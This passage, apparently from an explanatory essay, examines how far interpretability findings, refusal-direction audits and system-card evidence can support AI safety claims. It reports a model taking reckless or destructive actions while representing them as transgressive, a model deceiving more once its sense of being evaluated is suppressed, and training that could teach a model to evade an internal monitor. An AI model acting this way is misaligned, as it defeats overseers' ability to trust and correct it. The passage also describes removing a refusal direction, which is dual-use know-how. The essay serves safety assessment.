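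*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found attention heads that contribute to a direction common to the two kinds of refusal. Ablating these heads weakened the model's activation along that direction more than ablating random heads did. The paper describes the heads only as associated with the direction and states that the results don't establish a complete causal circuit.

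### What the audits certified

The audits of seven instruction-tuned models by He and colleagues, described earlier, show how much the form of a claim matters. The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims, but each certified claim was only that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to switch the model's answer at a required success rate, which ranged from 50% to 98%. The tasks were IOI, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions, so none of the certified claims is about a safety behaviour.

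At the 5% error level, about 11 of the 223 claims could have passed by chance even if all of them were false. The certified sets probably didn't pass by chance, because they all also exceeded their thresholds on thousands of new prompt pairs.

A separate audit covered refusal in the five models that refused most harmful requests. It certified that removing some direction prevents refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests, and that adding some direction makes the models refuse most harmless ones. In a further check on 572 requests, the models refused at most 1.4% after the removal, compared with 65% to 91% before.

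He and colleagues write that these tests certify that refusals "depend on one direction". But as with sets of heads, certifying one direction doesn't rule out others. The tests also defined refusal narrowly, counting a response only if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens. A model that began to answer and then stopped would count as not refusing.

Claims that something doesn't exist take many more interventions to check than claims that something does. The researchers certified all 118 claims that no smaller set of heads would be enough, and ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The 220 claims that some set is enough took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Even a complete search of the heads would provide no evidence about mechanisms in the MLP neurons.

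### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Either document can combine all four kinds of claim, and readers can easily mistake one kind for another.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. This could mean only that a representation of rule-breaking is active, which other valid explanations would not contradict. It could also mean that the model takes this information into account and acts anyway. This second reading is a claim about how the model chooses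 its actions, so it would require evidence that changing the representation changes the choice.

Fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation, according to allthings.how. The system card describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. With these suppressed, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and that it had not fully resolved the issue before release.

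This result is useful even if the suppressed representations aren't the only ones involved. It shows that changing the model's internal state can increase deception, which the transcripts alone might not have revealed. It is less reliable for estimating how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Suppose a model deceives in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it would otherwise recognise every test, and the suppression prevents this in only half of them, the measured rate would be 6% rather than 10%. The estimate could also be too high if the suppression disrupted something unrelated to tests, so matched controls are important.

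Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall and reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Read literally, the quoted phrase covers only what the assessment found, so a reader would also need to know which mechanisms the assessment could have detected before concluding that Opus 5 has no new dangerous mechanism. Any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would also carry over to the comparison.

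Newly discovered behaviour can change an assessment. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions that it became more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These examples all come from one developer, so they can't show how common such uses of internal evidence are.

### How much internal evidence can add

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability can't make a safety argument highly reliable by itself. He expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to detect deception with high reliability, and recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Multiplicity strengthens his argument, because researchers who understand one mechanism well may still have missed another. *Understanding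 AI from the Inside* similarly warns that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they depend on an incomplete understanding of the model.

Internal evidence can still be valuable when no explanation is unique. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal connections but identical input-output behaviour at a fixed delay. Testing that behaviour could never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. This was much easier than auditing a language model because the researchers knew which two networks they were comparing.

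A circuit can also be useful without being the only one. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the parameters of a single refusal circuit, although other circuits passed the same search. In all three models, this led to a lower rate of harmful answers than training the same number of randomly chosen parameters (5% against 20%, 11% against 20%, and 5% against 13%).

An extra test adds more if it fails in different cases from the existing tests. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal tests miss 30%, only 6% of dangerous models pass both when the misses are independent. The figure is still 20% when the internal tests miss every model that the behavioural tests miss. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may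 reflect shared assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that this makes Opus 4.8 unsafe.

Uniqueness matters most if training may have taught the model to pass the test. In the XOR network, the weights can shift continuously from one pair of neurons to the other without making any answer wrong. If training penalised the first pair's contribution to the output, it could reduce that contribution to zero without changing the network's behaviour. A monitor that measured only the first pair would then indicate that the problem was gone. The same could happen in a language model with several routes to a harmful behaviour, although the XOR example doesn't show how often it would.

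Keeping the test out of training reduces this risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions Anthropic's practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. Likewise, developers who train against an internal monitor need another check that had no influence on training.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor doesn't need a complete explanation of a model to judge whether the evidence supports a particular claim. The most useful questions are about what would have happened if the claim were false:

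- What exactly does the claim say? Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If activations predict refusal, researchers can say that the information is present. If changing the activations changes refusals, they can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompt.
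- Did the developer look for a rival circuit? Repeating a search from the same starting point isn't enough. Yu and colleagues found overlaps of 78% to 98% between successive training checkpoints when each search started from the previous circuit, far higher than between their independent searches. An assessor should ask for independent searches and for ablations of the rival circuits, both separately and together.
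- Which conclusions are true of every explanation that remains? In the study of 11 kinds of refusal, "the different kinds share a common component" is safer than "one direction is the refusal mechanism". If the surviving explanations recommend different edits, the developer should test each edit.
- What new behaviour does the explanation predict? The developer should record the prediction before running the test, as He and colleagues did, along with the result that would count against it. For a claim about removing a behaviour, the test should include unfamiliar prompts and further training, since either could bring another route into use.
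- Did the test influence the model or the explanation? Training may have taught the model to avoid a monitor, or the search may have rewarded the result that the developer now presents as evidence. In either case, the assessor should ask for a test that played no part in training or in the search.

If a developer claims that a model has no mechanism for a behaviour, the assessor should ask how often the search behind that claim finds planted mechanisms. Without that figure, there is little basis for interpreting a negative result. Even a search that finds 90% of planted mechanisms may still do worse on those that arise naturally.
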